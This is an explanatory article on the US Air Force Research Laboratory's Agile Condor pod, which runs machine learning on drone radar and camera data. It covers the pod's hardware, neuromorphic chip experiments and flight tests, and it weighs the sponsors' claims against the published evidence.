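# Agile Condor: the Air Force Research Laboratory's airborne computer for onboard machine learning

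## What Agile Condor was built to do

Agile Condor is a computer in a pod that hangs beneath the wing of a military drone and runs machine learning on the drone's radar and camera data during flight. The Information Directorate of the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it with SRC Inc., a not-for-profit defense contractor. The name also refers to the research program that built and flew the pod. Software on the computer can pick out objects of interest in the sensor data and send short reports about them, so people on the ground do not have to receive and search all the data.

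AFRL's Information Directorate, in Rome, New York, works on computing, communications and intelligence processing. It had 1,214 staff, 853 of them government employees and the rest contractors, according to an overview by the Air Force Research Laboratory (2023). The overview lists Agile Condor under neuromorphic computing, research on low-power chips modelled on networks of neurons. The program began in the directorate's Advanced Computing and Communications Division, according to the abstract of the conference paper *Agile Condor* (2015). SRC, based in Syracuse, New York, specializes in radar and electronic warfare. General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, which makes the MQ-9 Reaper drone, joined the program in 2019 to fit the pod to that aircraft.

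Most public descriptions of the program's aims come from the laboratory and these two companies, which sell the equipment involved. These descriptions are good evidence of what the sponsors wanted, but much weaker evidence of what the pod could do.

### The aircraft and its sensors

The Air Force calls its larger drones remotely piloted aircraft, because a crew flies them from a ground station over a radio or satellite link. Much of their work is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means watching an area, often for many hours, and reporting what is there. In *Agile Condor*, a set of AFRL slides with the same title as the paper, Barnell and Raymond (2015) proposed the pod for aircraft ranging from the RQ-7 Shadow, a fairly small drone, to the Reaper.

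The main imaging sensors on such aircraft are electro-optical cameras, which record visible light, and infrared cameras, which record heat. The pair is usually abbreviated EO/IR, and the continuous video they produce is called full-motion video. Infrared cameras work in the dark, but thick cloud blocks both kinds.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) supplies its own illumination, so it works by day or night, and it also works through cloud. From a single position, a radar antenna small enough for a drone cannot separate distant objects that are close together. SAR therefore combines echoes from many positions along the flight path, as if one very long antenna had received them all. *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (2018), which used simulated data, describes the procedure for an aircraft circling a target. The radar sends pulses that sweep steadily through a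 band of frequencies and records the echoes at each point on the orbit. Software then forms the image by back-projection. For each spot on the ground, it calculates how long an echo would have taken to reach each position of the aircraft, and adds up the matching parts of all the recordings. These contributions reinforce one another where something solid reflected the pulses and largely cancel elsewhere, so the brightness of each pixel represents the strength of the reflection.

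A radar therefore records a large volume of echoes, which a computer must process before anyone can look at the scene. This was still a problem in 2026, when Flynn, Ivanov and Yazıcı wrote in *Online CS-based SAR Edge-Mapping* that target recognition from SAR often takes place after collection, so the aircraft has to store the returned signals until then.

### More data than the link can carry

SRC described the problem most fully in a 2016 press release, which the drone news site UAS Vision reprinted as *On-Board HPEC Processing of Big Data in a Pod*. Drones at that time had two ways to deliver their data. One was to store everything until landing, so operators saw nothing, however urgent, until the aircraft returned. Limits on size, weight and power (SWaP) also restrict how much storage a drone can carry, and SRC wrote that the mission ends once that storage is full.

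The alternative was to transmit data during the mission, which is quicker but takes power and bandwidth, and large files clog the link. By the time an image has arrived and an analyst has opened it, the scene may have changed. SRC also said that analysts could not fully review the data they already received, a problem that a faster radio would not solve. The War Zone's *Reaper Drone Flies With Podded AI* (2020) described wide-area surveillance systems such as the Air Force's Gorgon Stare as the worst case, because they collect so much imagery at once.

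SRC's release attaches no data volumes or link speeds to these complaints. An illustration with round numbers, which describe no particular aircraft, gives a sense of the scale. Take an uncompressed color image of 5,000 by 5,000 pixels, with one byte for each of the three color bands:

5,000 × 5,000 × 3 bytes = 75 megabytes = 600 megabits

Over a link that carries 10 megabits a second, this image takes 60 seconds to send. A camera taking one such image every second would produce data 60 times as fast as the link could carry it and fill 270 gigabytes of storage in an hour.

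Suppose instead that software on the aircraft finds a vehicle in the image and cuts out a small square around it. Such a cut-out is an image chip. A chip of 128 by 128 pixels with a single band needs far less:

128 × 128 × 1 byte = 16,384 bytes ≈ 0.13 megabits

The same link carries it in about 13 milliseconds, so the link could send some 4,600 chips in the time it takes to send the full image. The chip size is realistic because it matches the size of the images in MSTAR, a widely used collection of radar images of ground vehicles, as described in *Accurate, Low-latency, Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition on FPGA* (2023).

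This comparison somewhat overstates the chip's advantage. Part of the difference comes from dropping two color bands, and a full-color chip would take 39 milliseconds to send. Compressing the large image ten to one would cut its time to six seconds. The chip would still be much faster to send after either correction. A more serious problem is that the comparison leaves out the effect of mistakes. If the software overlooks a vehicle, an analyst with the whole image can still notice it, but one with only chips has no way of knowing it was there. According to The War Zone, Agile Condor would discard imagery in which it found nothing useful. SRC itself writes of sending imagery selectively, which would leave room to keep the rest on board, as far as storage allowed, for someone to check after landing.

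Edge computing means processing data where the sensors collect it, in this case on the aircraft, instead of at a ground station. SRC's web page *High Performance Embedded Computing* presents it as the answer to both bottlenecks, since the aircraft processes the data first and sends down only what matters. The 2016 release described one way this might work, called "detect and notify". The aircraft would search a large area using only the sensors best able to pick up anomalies, leaving the others idle to save power. When the software marked a point of interest, the system would point a more specialized sensor, such as a camera, at it and then alert the operators, who would examine the result. SRC described this as something future systems would do and did not attribute it to the pod it had just delivered.

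### Three goals

The program has three goals, which its sponsors tend to mention together: saving bandwidth, finding and nominating targets faster, and continuing a mission after the link to the ground has failed. These goals place different demands on the software. Even a crude filter that throws out empty desert and open sea would save some bandwidth. Nominating targets requires software that can tell one kind of object from another. An aircraft without a link has to act on its own results with nobody able to correct them.

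General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, made the boldest claim about saving bandwidth. It wrote in *GA-ASI To Demonstrate Agile Condor Capability for USAF* (2019) that an aircraft in a fully autonomous mode could open its satellite link only when it had a target's image and location to send. The company described this possibility before it had fitted the pod to its aircraft, and the announcement gave no figure for the bandwidth saved.

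The second goal concerns time. Target nomination means proposing a detected object as a possible target to a human operator, who decides what to do about it. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, divides recognition into detection, which locates regions of a large image that may contain a target, and classification, which assigns the target to a category. Nomination adds the step of reporting to the operator. General Atomics described the aim as an MQ-9 that could survey a large area, identify "pre-defined targets of interest" and transmit their locations. "Pre-defined" limits the software to looking for what someone chose before the flight. SRC also spoke of anomalies, a looser category that includes anything out of the ordinary.

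On its website, SRC promises alerts from the pod within minutes, where decisions used to take hours, days or even weeks, but it cites no trial that timed the two. SRC illustrated the intended use in a video, which the aviation magazine FlightGlobal described in 2020. The system spots a man on a rooftop with a rocket-propelled grenade and identifies him by facial recognition as an enemy combatant, and a commander sends an approaching convoy by a safer road. The video is advertising, and facial recognition from a drone is far harder than telling a truck from a tank.

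The third goal is the oldest in the public record. Barnell and Raymond opened their 2015 slides with it, in a concept of operations (a sketch of how a military user would employ the system) that has five steps:

1. The aircraft loses GPS and its communications, or both become unreliable.
2. It falls back on advanced algorithms for navigation and target recognition.
3. Agile Condor provides the extra processing that these algorithms need.
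4. The aircraft uses their results to avoid a threat.
5. The mission continues.

Jamming is the obvious cause of the first step, and the slides list it among the challenges, along with cyberattacks and surface-to-air threats. Without GPS the aircraft needs another way to determine its position, and without a link the crew cannot steer or warn it, so onboard software has to do both jobs. The concept does not specify which navigation method the aircraft would use or how it would choose a new route.

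In this scenario, nobody on the ground can receive a target nomination, and the aircraft needs to recognize objects mainly to avoid those that might shoot it down. Later in the slides, Barnell and Raymond listed the benefits they expected from planned research. With a human in the loop, they expected better situational awareness and less communication. With the human out of the loop, they expected the aircraft to continue its ISR mission and survive unexpected threats.

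Five years later a Pentagon official described a more modest purpose. Army Col. Brad Boyd was chief of warfighting operations at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's central office for AI. The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning* (2020) lists him as a speaker at a press briefing on September 10, 2020. Aviation Today reported that Boyd told journalists Agile Condor would help an MQ-9 keep operating when it would otherwise return to base. The aircraft could "continue to look at the targets it was looking at" until it regained contact with the ground station. Inside Defense, a trade news service, wrote that the pod lets a Reaper watch targets for extended periods even if it loses the connection.

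The aircraft Boyd described does less than the one in the 2015 slides. It keeps its sensors on targets it was already following when the link dropped, and in his reported remarks he doesn't mention navigating without GPS or evading missiles. This is an easier problem because the software has to keep track of a known object, not search for new ones. Boyd did hope for more, and said his center's Smart Sensor project was working with the Air Force on the pod to allow "essentially autonomous tracking of whatever you want on the battlefield, theoretically". That capability was still theoretical at the time. Two months later, the center awarded General Atomics $93.3 million for Smart Sensor. In its announcement, *GA-ASI Awarded Smart Sensor Contract* (2020), the company described using onboard AI to control the sensors and direct autonomous flight, which is closer to the 2015 idea.

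### Contract and schedule

AFRL was working on the design by September 2015, when Barnell and Raymond presented their slides. According to Shephard Media's *USAF lab gets first Agile Condor pod* (2016), SRC did the work under a three-year research and development contract with the laboratory and announced on September 19, 2016 that it had delivered the first pod.

The other dates from this period are plans. The 2015 slides list a flight test for October 2016, and SRC's press release still gave the fall of that year. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) and Machine Learning Demonstrated in Flight Using Agile Condor* (2018), from AFRL, dates the first in-flight demonstrations of machine learning on the pod to June to August 2017. The pod may have flown earlier without machine learning. SRC also expected to deliver a "complete" system, with embedded computing, at the end of 2017. *U.S. Air Force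 Research Lab Receives its First Agile Condor Pod System*, from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, calls this a "second system", so SRC may have meant either another pod or a finished version of the first.

In September 2019 General Atomics announced a separate Air Force contract to demonstrate the pod on a company-owned MQ-9, with ten months set aside for integration. The company reported the first flight a year later.

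The 2015 paper gives Agile Condor's objective as exploring and developing solutions for future Air Force needs. A webinar notice from CSIAC, a Defense Department information center, calls it a "flexible airborne testbed" for trying out hardware and software. None of these contracts was for equipment to put into service. SRC now offers the system for use on land, at sea and in space as well as in the air, according to its current product page, *Agile Condor High-Performance Embedded Computing*.

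## The computer inside the pod

Inside the pod's outer shell, a sealed metal chassis holds the computer boards. Barnell and Raymond set out the design in their 2015 slides. AFRL and SRC modified a pod that was already certified for flight so that it could cool a computer. The pod's aircraft mounting and aerodynamics follow MIL-STD-8591, a US military standard for equipment that aircraft carry externally.

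Outside air enters through a filtered inlet, flows over fins on the chassis and leaves through an exhaust. The chassis is sealed, so this air never touches the electronics. Heat from the boards passes through solid metal to the chassis walls (conduction cooling), and the airflow carries it away from the fins. SRC advertises the system for use above 20,000 feet, where the air is very cold but only about half as dense as at sea level, so a given volume removes less heat.

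The chassis has 14 slots along a backplane, the circuit board that the other boards plug into and exchange data through. An 800-watt supply powers them. The computing takes place in three groups of boards, which Barnell and Raymond called processing slices. Each slice has two boards that pair an Intel i7 processor with a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once and therefore suits both radar processing and neural networks. The GPUs were mobile versions of Nvidia's Kepler generation. With each board rated at 1,096 billion operations a second, the whole computer comes to:

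3 slices × 2 boards × 1,096 billion ≈ 6.6 trillion operations per second

The design also leaves room for fiber-optic links and a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The FPGA would prepare sensor data before it reaches the processors.

### Standard boards

The boards follow 3U VPX, an industry standard for rugged computers that fixes a board's size at 100 by 160 millimeters and specifies its connectors. A military aircraft may fly for decades, but faster processors come out every year or two, so a computer built from custom parts would quickly fall behind. With standard boards, engineers can replace an old processor with a newer commercial one and keep the chassis and the flight-certified shell. SRC gave this reason for using them in the 2016 delivery announcement, which Unmanned Systems Technology also published as *SRC Develops Agile Condor Pod System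 for US Air Force* (2016). The company expected quicker upgrades, lower lifetime costs and less downtime, but gave no figures.

Later hardware gives this argument some support. In 2023 IBM unveiled NorthPole, an AI chip that did not exist when AFRL designed the pod. *Breakthrough edge AI inference performance using NorthPole in 3U VPX form factor* (Akopyan, Risk and colleagues, 2024) describes the chip on a board of the same format. Such a board would physically fit the pod's slots, but it might not work there. VPX lets designers assign many of the connector pins differently, so two boards that both meet the standard may need different wiring behind them.

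Further standards are meant to close that gap. The 2015 slides mention "design considerations" for OpenVPX, which defines a set of permitted wiring layouts. SRC now describes Agile Condor as "developed in alignment with" the technical standard of SOSA, the Sensor Open Systems Architecture, which narrows the choices further so that boards from different suppliers can work together. SRC's claim of alignment is weaker than certification by an outside body, and it may describe the product SRC sells today better than the pod it delivered in 2016.

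### Computing power and electrical power

SRC announced in 2016 that the pod delivered more than 7.5 teraflops at better than 15 gigaflops per watt. A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second on numbers with decimal points, and a gigaflop is a billion. Dividing one figure by the other gives the approximate electrical power:

7,500 gigaflops ÷ 15 gigaflops per watt = 500 watts

This agrees with the 2015 plan, in which Barnell and Raymond expected 5 to 10 teraflops from 400 to 500 watts, and the power draw is well below the 800-watt supply. The announced speed is somewhat higher than the 6.6 trillion operations per second in the original design. SRC may have fitted newer boards or counted operations differently.

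Both figures are specifications, and SRC named no program that ran at this speed. Chip makers usually quote the peak rate, which assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy. Real software runs slower, often much slower, because the units have to wait for data. The figures therefore show how large a computer the pod held, but not how many images it could process.

AFRL had flown other hardware over Utah in July 2015, before SRC delivered the pod. That equipment was rated at 18 teraflops and drew 1,400 watts:

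18,000 gigaflops ÷ 1,400 watts ≈ 12.9 gigaflops per watt

It would have overloaded the pod's power supply, so these numbers do not describe Agile Condor as designed. The pod was only about 17% more efficient. Most of the drop from 1,400 watts to 500 came from making the computer less than half as fast. A much larger gain in efficiency would require a different kind of chip, and AFRL was already looking for one.

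### How a neuromorphic chip differs from a GPU

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that training has adjusted. To run the network, a GPU fetches the weights from memory, multiplies them by the inputs, adds up the products and stores the results for the next layer. It does this for every part of the image, including the empty parts. Much of the time and energy goes into moving numbers between the memory and the processor. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician who described this type of computer in 1945, as DefenseScoop's *What IBM’s new AI-enabling, brain-inspired computer chips could mean for DOD* (2023) explains.

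A neuromorphic chip keeps the weights beside the circuits that use them. These circuits, called neurons, communicate by spikes, brief signals that are either present or absent. In a simple version, each neuron keeps a running total *v*. At every time step it adds the weights of the connections on which a spike has just arrived:

*v* ← *v* + Σ *wᵢsᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of connection *i*, and *sᵢ* is 1 if a spike arrived on it and 0 if none did. When *v* reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out its own spike and resets. With a threshold of 10, spikes arriving in turn on connections of weight 4, 3 and 5 would bring *v* to 4, 7 and then 12, so the third would make the neuron fire. Since *sᵢ* is always 0 or 1, the chip needs no multiplication, and a neuron that receives no spikes does almost no computation.

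Energy use therefore depends largely on the number of spikes. Intel's first Loihi chip uses about 15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each time a spike crosses a connection, and handles 30 billion such events a second, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). Multiplying the two gives 0.45 watts. But Loihi stores each weight in at most nine bits, so developers have to adapt a network to less precise numbers. They also have to turn ordinary images into spikes, and a detailed photograph may produce so many that the chip is rarely idle.

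AFRL's interest in neuromorphic hardware began with IBM's TrueNorth, a chip with a million neurons and 256 million connections. The laboratory became its first paying customer in 2014 with a $550,000 contract, according to MIT Technology Review's *Air Force Tests IBM’s Brain-Inspired Chip as an Aerial Tank Spotter*. The following year, Barnell and Raymond listed 17 small TrueNorth boards for delivery that autumn. They expected neuromorphic hardware to provide 100 to 1,000 times as much processing where size, weight and power are limited. AFRL's first reported gain was smaller. TrueNorth identified vehicles in radar images about as accurately as a conventional high-powered computer while using less than a twentieth of the energy. The pod's mobile GPUs were probably more energy-efficient than that computer, so TrueNorth's advantage over them may have been smaller.

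### Sixteen TrueNorth processors

AFRL and SRC reported further experiments, with TrueNorth in 2019 and Loihi in 2020. All the results come from the laboratory and its contractor, and the public record does not establish that either chip flew in the pod. SRC's 2016 announcement is ambiguous, because it says the pod can use "neuromorphic computing techniques" on board but also describes neuromorphic computing as an advance the design prepares for. The abstract of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) and Machine Learning Demonstrated in Flight Using Agile Condor*, which covers the flights of 2017 and 2018, names several types of neural network but no neuromorphic chip. Avionics (2018) reported that in August 2018 AFRL still expected to demonstrate, by 2019, airborne target recognition developed on its TrueNorth hardware. Defense Daily's *Drone Likely First to Receive Neuromorphic Computing Under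 U.S. Air Force Effort* describes use on a drone as possible in the following five years.

The 2019 test ran on Blue Raven, a rack-mounted server that IBM delivered to AFRL in 2018. It has 64 TrueNorth processors on four boards. *Low Power Computing and Simultaneous Multi-Int processing using IBM's NS16e 16-Chip Neuromorphic* (Barnell and Cicotta, 2019) describes an experiment that divided the 16 processors on one board between two kinds of sensor data. Eight sorted radar image chips from the MSTAR vehicle collection into two classes, while the other eight sorted overhead color photographs from the US Geological Survey into 26. Each processor ran its own copy of the network, and the team kept spikes from one sensor's data off the processors working on the other's.

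Each half of the board classified 8,000 image chips a second, for a total of 16,000. The optical half took three seconds to process a photograph of 5,000 by 5,000 pixels, which implies about 24,000 image chips per photograph. These could be squares of roughly 32 by 32 pixels laid edge to edge, or larger squares that overlap. At this speed, keeping up with a camera that takes one such photograph every second would require three times as many processors as the optical half has, or 24.

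The 16 processors together drew at most 5.5 watts, or about 0.34 watts each. Barnell and Cicotta listed this figure beside an efficiency of 1,066 inferences per watt, an inference being one classified image chip, but the two do not match:

16,000 ÷ 5.5 watts ≈ 2,909 per second per watt
16,000 ÷ 1,066 ≈ 15 watts

The second line must count more than the processors. *Demonstrating Advanced Machine Learning and Neuromorphic Computing Using IBM’s NS16e* (2020), a conference paper by the same team, reports in its abstract that the whole board never used more than 15 watts, with the processors using less than 5 of them. That is consistent with the total of under 60 watts that Barnell and Cicotta gave for all four boards, although AFRL had told Avionics a year earlier that Blue Raven used 40. None of these totals appears to include the server that fed the boards, which has two ten-core processors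 and two large GPUs for training. An aircraft would not need the training GPUs, but it would need a conventional computer to cut up the images and pass them to the neuromorphic board.

The system reached 99% accuracy on the optical data. AFRL withheld the accuracy on radar data, along with the precision (the share of reported detections that are correct), the recall (the share of real targets that the system finds) and the tables showing which classes the system confused. The published results therefore show that the board could process radar images quickly on little power, but not how well it recognized objects in them. Even if the 99% accuracy held across a large photograph, the system would misclassify about 240 of 24,000 image chips.

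### Intel's Loihi

In September 2020 the team presented *Target Classification in Synthetic Aperture Radar and Optical Imagery Using Loihi Neuromorphic* (Barnell, Raymond and colleagues, 2020), which used a different chip, Intel's first Loihi, on the same two kinds of imagery. Loihi has 128 cores with 1,024 neurons each, or about 131,000 in total, roughly an eighth as many as one TrueNorth processor. According to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications*, engineers can also program Loihi to adjust its own weights as it runs, in response to the timing of spikes or to a reward signal.

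Because AFRL withheld TrueNorth's radar accuracy, nobody outside the program can rank the two chips on radar images. A fair comparison would run the same images through both chips, with the same classes and at equal accuracy, and measure the energy used by the same parts of each system. In the TrueNorth test, processing one image used about 0.34 millijoules for the processors alone and 0.94 millijoules for the whole board.

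### Loihi 2, NorthPole and after

AFRL continued with Intel's hardware. In July 2021 it gave SRC a contract to develop learning on the chip itself (SRC, 2021). SRC contrasted this with ordinary machine learning, which relies on models trained extensively beforehand. A chip that learns in use could in principle adapt to new surroundings. In 2022 AFRL was the first research partner to receive Kapoho Point, a board about three inches square with eight of Intel's second-generation Loihi 2 chips. In *Intel Labs Launches Loihi 2-Based 'Kapoho Point' Board* (AIwire, 2022), Qing Wu, a senior scientist at the laboratory, said the attraction was still the hardware's suitability for aircraft and spacecraft, where space, weight and power are limited.

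This work became part of Neuromorphic Computing Intelligence Systems+ (NICS+), an applied research program that puts neuromorphic chips into airborne and space experiments. AFRL's fact sheet *Neuromorphic Computing for Space* (2023) lists several such experiments planned for fiscal years 2023 and 2024. One launched on November 11, 2023, aboard FalconSAT-X, a small satellite that AFRL developed with the US Air Force Academy. The fact sheet gives no results from orbit, but it suggests that a power draw of about 100 milliwatts could let small satellites run their computers around the clock.

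IBM replaced TrueNorth with NorthPole, partly with Air Force money. NorthPole also keeps its memory on the chip, but it multiplies low-precision numbers instead of using spikes. DefenseScoop reported that AFRL was among the government laboratories developing uses for it in 2023. On the 3U VPX board, Akopyan and colleagues ran a network that locates objects in images. It processed 969 images a second, each 640 by 640 pixels, while the whole board used 73.5 watts. They then retrained the network on overhead imagery and reached 225 images a second, each 1,280 by 1,280 pixels, at 70.7 watts. Sixteen such images cover a 5,000-by-5,000-pixel photograph, so the board could search one in about 0.07 seconds, compared with three seconds for eight TrueNorth processors. The team did not publish the retrained network's accuracy, and they tested the board in an ordinary server.

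MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded defense research center, has since flown NorthPole on its own radar test aircraft, rather than in Agile Condor, over Joint Base Cape Cod in Massachusetts. The laboratory's *NorthPole AI Processor Flight Testing* reports that the chip "accurately detected test vehicles" as the data arrived and used much less power than other commercial AI processors. The laboratory gave no figures for either claim.

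Intel's Loihi 2 chip also comes in a version for VPX, the pod's family of board standards. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) lists this version with 16 million neurons, about as many as the 16 TrueNorth processors had in 2019. Conventional low-power chips compete for the same place on the aircraft. In 2026 an Air National Guard test officer said that the Air Force had flown SAKURA-II, an AI chip from EdgeCortix, in a large exercise, according to Microwaves & RF's *Edge AI Platform Proves Readiness to USAF*.

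## Onboard target recognition and the flight tests

Agile Condor's recognition software has to turn raw sensor data into a short report for an operator. The public summaries of the flights describe parts of this process. For other parts, the best evidence comes from ground experiments by the same AFRL and SRC team, though the software that flew may have worked differently.

### From radar echoes to candidates

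Barnell and Raymond designed the pod so that it could take data from sensors elsewhere on the aircraft or carry its own radio sensor behind a nose or tail that radio waves can pass through. On the MQ-9, Agile Condor processed data from the aircraft's own camera and radar, although press reports sometimes call it a sensor pod.

The team's software for turning echoes into images is AirWASP, short for Airborne Wide Area SAR Processing. It is older than the pod. Usmail, Little and Zuber (2014), in *Evolution of embedded processing for wide area surveillance*, described it as a modular framework for long surveillance missions aboard a crewed aircraft, developed for a program called Gotcha II. SRC calls the software "distributed", meaning that several processors share the work. SAR suits this arrangement. In back-projection, every pulse contributes to every pixel, so an image of 5,000 by 5,000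 pixels made from 5,000 pulses (round numbers, for illustration) requires:

5,000 × 5,000 × 5,000 = 125 billion contributions

No pixel depends on any other, so each processor can build its own patch of ground.

It is unclear whether AirWASP ever ran in the pod. In its 2016 delivery announcement, carried by Unmanned Systems Technology, SRC wrote that AirWASP and the pod together could give drones "assisted autonomy". But on its web page about the technology, SRC lists the connection between them under "future capabilities". The only AirWASP flights in the program's public record took place in 2015, on other hardware.

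Once there is an image, the software has to decide where to look. In their 2019 laboratory test, Barnell and Cicotta used a "filter and threshold" algorithm to pick out candidates in radar images, but did not describe it further. A common method of this kind compares each pixel with the ground around it. The filter calculates the average brightness *μ* of a surrounding ring, and the software marks the pixel if its own brightness *x* exceeds that average by a chosen factor *α*:

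*x* > *αμ*

Even bare ground produces some bright pixels by chance, because echoes from many small reflectors within a pixel sometimes reinforce one another. In the simplest statistical model of this effect, the probability that an empty pixel passes the test is e^(−*α*). For an image of 25 million pixels, the expected number of false marks is:

*α* = 10: 25,000,000 × e^(−10) ≈ 1,135
*α* = 15: 25,000,000 × e^(−15) ≈ 8

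Real scenes would produce more false marks, since fences, buildings and rocks also reflect strongly. A higher threshold removes many of these marks but also misses vehicles that reflect weakly, and objects missed at this step never reach the classifier.

The threshold also sets the classifier's workload. Barnell and Cicotta found that processing time for the radar images varied with the number of candidates. At their reported rate of 8,000 image chips a second, classifying 1,135 candidates would take about 0.14 seconds.

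Neural networks can find candidates too. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) and Machine Learning Demonstrated in Flight Using Agile Condor*, the 2018 paper on the first machine-learning flights, lists "region proposal networks" among its keywords. Such a network scans an image and scores a set of boxes at each position by how likely they are to contain an object. It then adjusts the edges of the best boxes and passes them to a classifier. The keywords also include anomaly detection, which looks for anything that differs from its surroundings and needs no list of target types.

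### From candidates to a report

The software next cuts an image chip around each candidate. With pixels half a meter apart, a chip of 128 by 128 pixels covers 64 by 64 meters of ground, enough for a vehicle, its radar shadow and some background. A neural network then scores the chip for each class it has learned, and the software labels the chip with the highest-scoring class.

Tracking links detections over time. A simple tracker predicts where each known object should appear next:

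predicted position = last position + velocity × elapsed time

A truck moving at 15 meters per second should be 30 meters farther along after two seconds. If the software finds a truck close to that point, it treats the two detections as the same vehicle and corrects its estimate of the velocity. Tracking also helps remove false alarms, because a random bright spot rarely reappears where a moving vehicle should be.

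The last step is to send selected detections to an operator. The War Zone reported in 2020 that the general idea was still for a person to decide how to act on them, including whether to strike.

The table shows how much of this chain the program has described in public.

| Step | Public summaries of the flights | Ground experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Form a radar image | AirWASP did this in 2015, on earlier hardware | Not described |
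| Find candidates | Object and anomaly detection, 2017–2018; detection on the MQ-9, 2020 | Filter and threshold, for radar |
| Cut image chips | Not described | Radar and optical chips |
| Classify | Target classification, 2017–2018; identification on the MQ-9, 2020 | Two radar classes, 26 optical classes |
| Track | Listed as a function of the software on the MQ-9 | Not described |
| Report to an operator | Described as a capability, with no account of an actual report | Not described |

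### Utah, 2015, and the test planned for 2016

The program's first reported flights were over Utah in July 2015, more than a year before SRC delivered the pod. Barnell and Raymond called them "embedded real-time experiments" with AirWASP, which implies that the computer processed the radar data during the flight. One of the two results they published is a radar image, labelled "preliminary", with pixels half a meter apart. At that spacing, a truck 7 meters long and 2.5 meters wide covers about 14 by 5 pixels, enough to show its size and rough outline.

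The other is a range-Doppler plot, which sorts echoes by distance and by change in frequency. An object moving toward the radar raises the frequency of the echo by:

*f* = 2*v*/*λ*

Here *v* is the speed of approach and *λ* is the wavelength. With a wavelength of 3 centimeters, a common choice for imaging radar, a vehicle approaching at 10 meters per second shifts the echo by about 670 hertz. The aircraft's own motion also shifts echoes from the ground by an amount that depends on direction, so a moving vehicle stands out when its shift differs from that of the surrounding ground. The plot's label, "Flight 1, Orbit 4, Dwell 1609", shows that the aircraft was circling.

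Barnell and Raymond did not name the aircraft or say how long it took to form an image, and they reported no target recognition. The flights are evidence that the team could process radar data in the air with a computer that drew 1,400 watts, about three times the pod's planned power.

The same slides describe the "processing pod" as "flight tested", although the pod wasn't finished until a year later. The phrase probably refers to the existing shell that AFRL and SRC adapted, which another slide describes as flight certified.

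AFRL planned to test the pod itself in October 2016, weeks after SRC announced its delivery. No public report confirms that the test took place. In 2020, Aviation Today reported only that the Air Force had scheduled it, and The War Zone could not tell whether the pod had flown on any aircraft before General Atomics began its work in 2019.

### Machine learning in flight, 2017 and 2018

AFRL had published an answer to that question two years earlier. In September 2018, the team presented a paper at a computing conference in Waltham, Massachusetts, reporting that it had demonstrated machine learning on Agile Condor in flight from June to August 2017 and again in May 2018. The team described this as a first. It ran the tests itself and gave specific dates, so the paper is good evidence that the computer flew before 2019. However, the abstract refers to the Agile Condor "architecture", so the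 computer may have been in its pod under a wing or inside a larger aircraft.

The computer processed data from several sensors, including optical cameras, full-motion video and radar. It ran two machine-learning methods side by side on the same data, so the team could compare them immediately. This is a sensible way to test software in the air because light, weather and viewing angle change between flights, and a method tested on a clearer day might do better for that reason alone.

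But comparing two methods does not measure the accuracy of either, because both could miss the same truck and still agree. To count errors, the team would have needed an independent record of what was on the ground, for example from GPS recorders on the vehicles. The abstract does not mention such a record or give any error rates, and it does not identify the two methods, the aircraft, the location or the targets. It lists three types of neural network that the system "can" use, including recurrent networks for sequences such as video, but does not state which were used in the flights.

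The abstract exists in two versions. In the conference program, IEEE HPEC's *2018 IEEE High Performance Extreme Computing Conference* (2018), the team wrote of developing algorithms to exploit data "on a neuromorphic compute platform". The version published with the paper has only "a platform", and it adds the word "prototype" to the description of the machine-learning techniques. The changes may be only editing, but the more cautious wording fits the lack of public evidence that a neuromorphic chip flew in the pod.

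In an undated webinar notice that may refer to the same flights, CSIAC says the system detected and classified "several ground-based objects and signals". The word "signals" suggests the software also recognized radio or radar transmissions, which the abstract does not mention.

### The MQ-9 at Grand Forks

The 2019 contract to demonstrate the pod on an MQ-9 included a flight phase, which General Atomics described as an experiment to determine which machine-learning methods best find, identify and track selected targets.

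On September 3, 2020, General Atomics announced that it had flown the pod on a Reaper at its training center in Grand Forks, North Dakota, with support from SRC. The pod's software used the aircraft's electro-optical and infrared camera and its Lynx SAR, which General Atomics makes, to "detect, correlate, identify, and track targets of interest". The company did not explain "correlate", which could mean matching detections over time or matching an object in the radar image with the same object in the video. The second reading fits the 2019 announcement, in which the company's president, David Alexander, spoke of fusing sensor data.

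FlightGlobal called this "the first test flight". It was the pod's first on an MQ-9, but Agile Condor had been flight-tested before.

Alexander called the result "proof positive" that the technology could "accurately and effectively" shorten the time from observation to action. The announcement contains no measurements to support this. General Atomics gave no accuracy or false-alarm rate, did not compare the system's speed with a human analyst's, and did not state how many flights it made or when. It also did not say which methods worked best, although the experiment's stated purpose was to find out. The company wrote that onboard computing "enables" target nomination, but did not report that the aircraft had nominated a target to anyone during the test.

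SRC described the task more fully in 2021, writing that the system had detected, tracked and classified convoys in urban areas using radar and video. This is harder than finding a vehicle in open desert, because buildings hide vehicles and return strong radar echoes of their own, and civilian traffic surrounds the convoy. SRC gave no error rates either, so its account doesn't show how often the software succeeded.

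It is also uncertain whose software flew on the MQ-9. According to Defense Update, General Atomics intended to combine the best available AI with work from its own automation group. Nand Mulchandani, who headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told reporters that the center was also working with AFRL and General Atomics on algorithms, deployment and testing, especially for detecting objects in full-motion video (Munoz, *JAIC Smart Sensor plays key role in USAF advanced ISR pod prototype*). The MQ-9 software may therefore have had little in common with what AFRL and SRC ran in the laboratory or on the 2017 and 2018 flights, so results from one set of tests can't be assumed to hold for another.

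### Classified tests and Smart Sensor

A week after the Grand Forks announcement, Col. Boyd of the same center told reporters that Agile Condor would undergo classified testing over the next year and that no unclassified demonstrations were scheduled. No public statement confirms that the testing took place, and any measurements from it remain secret.

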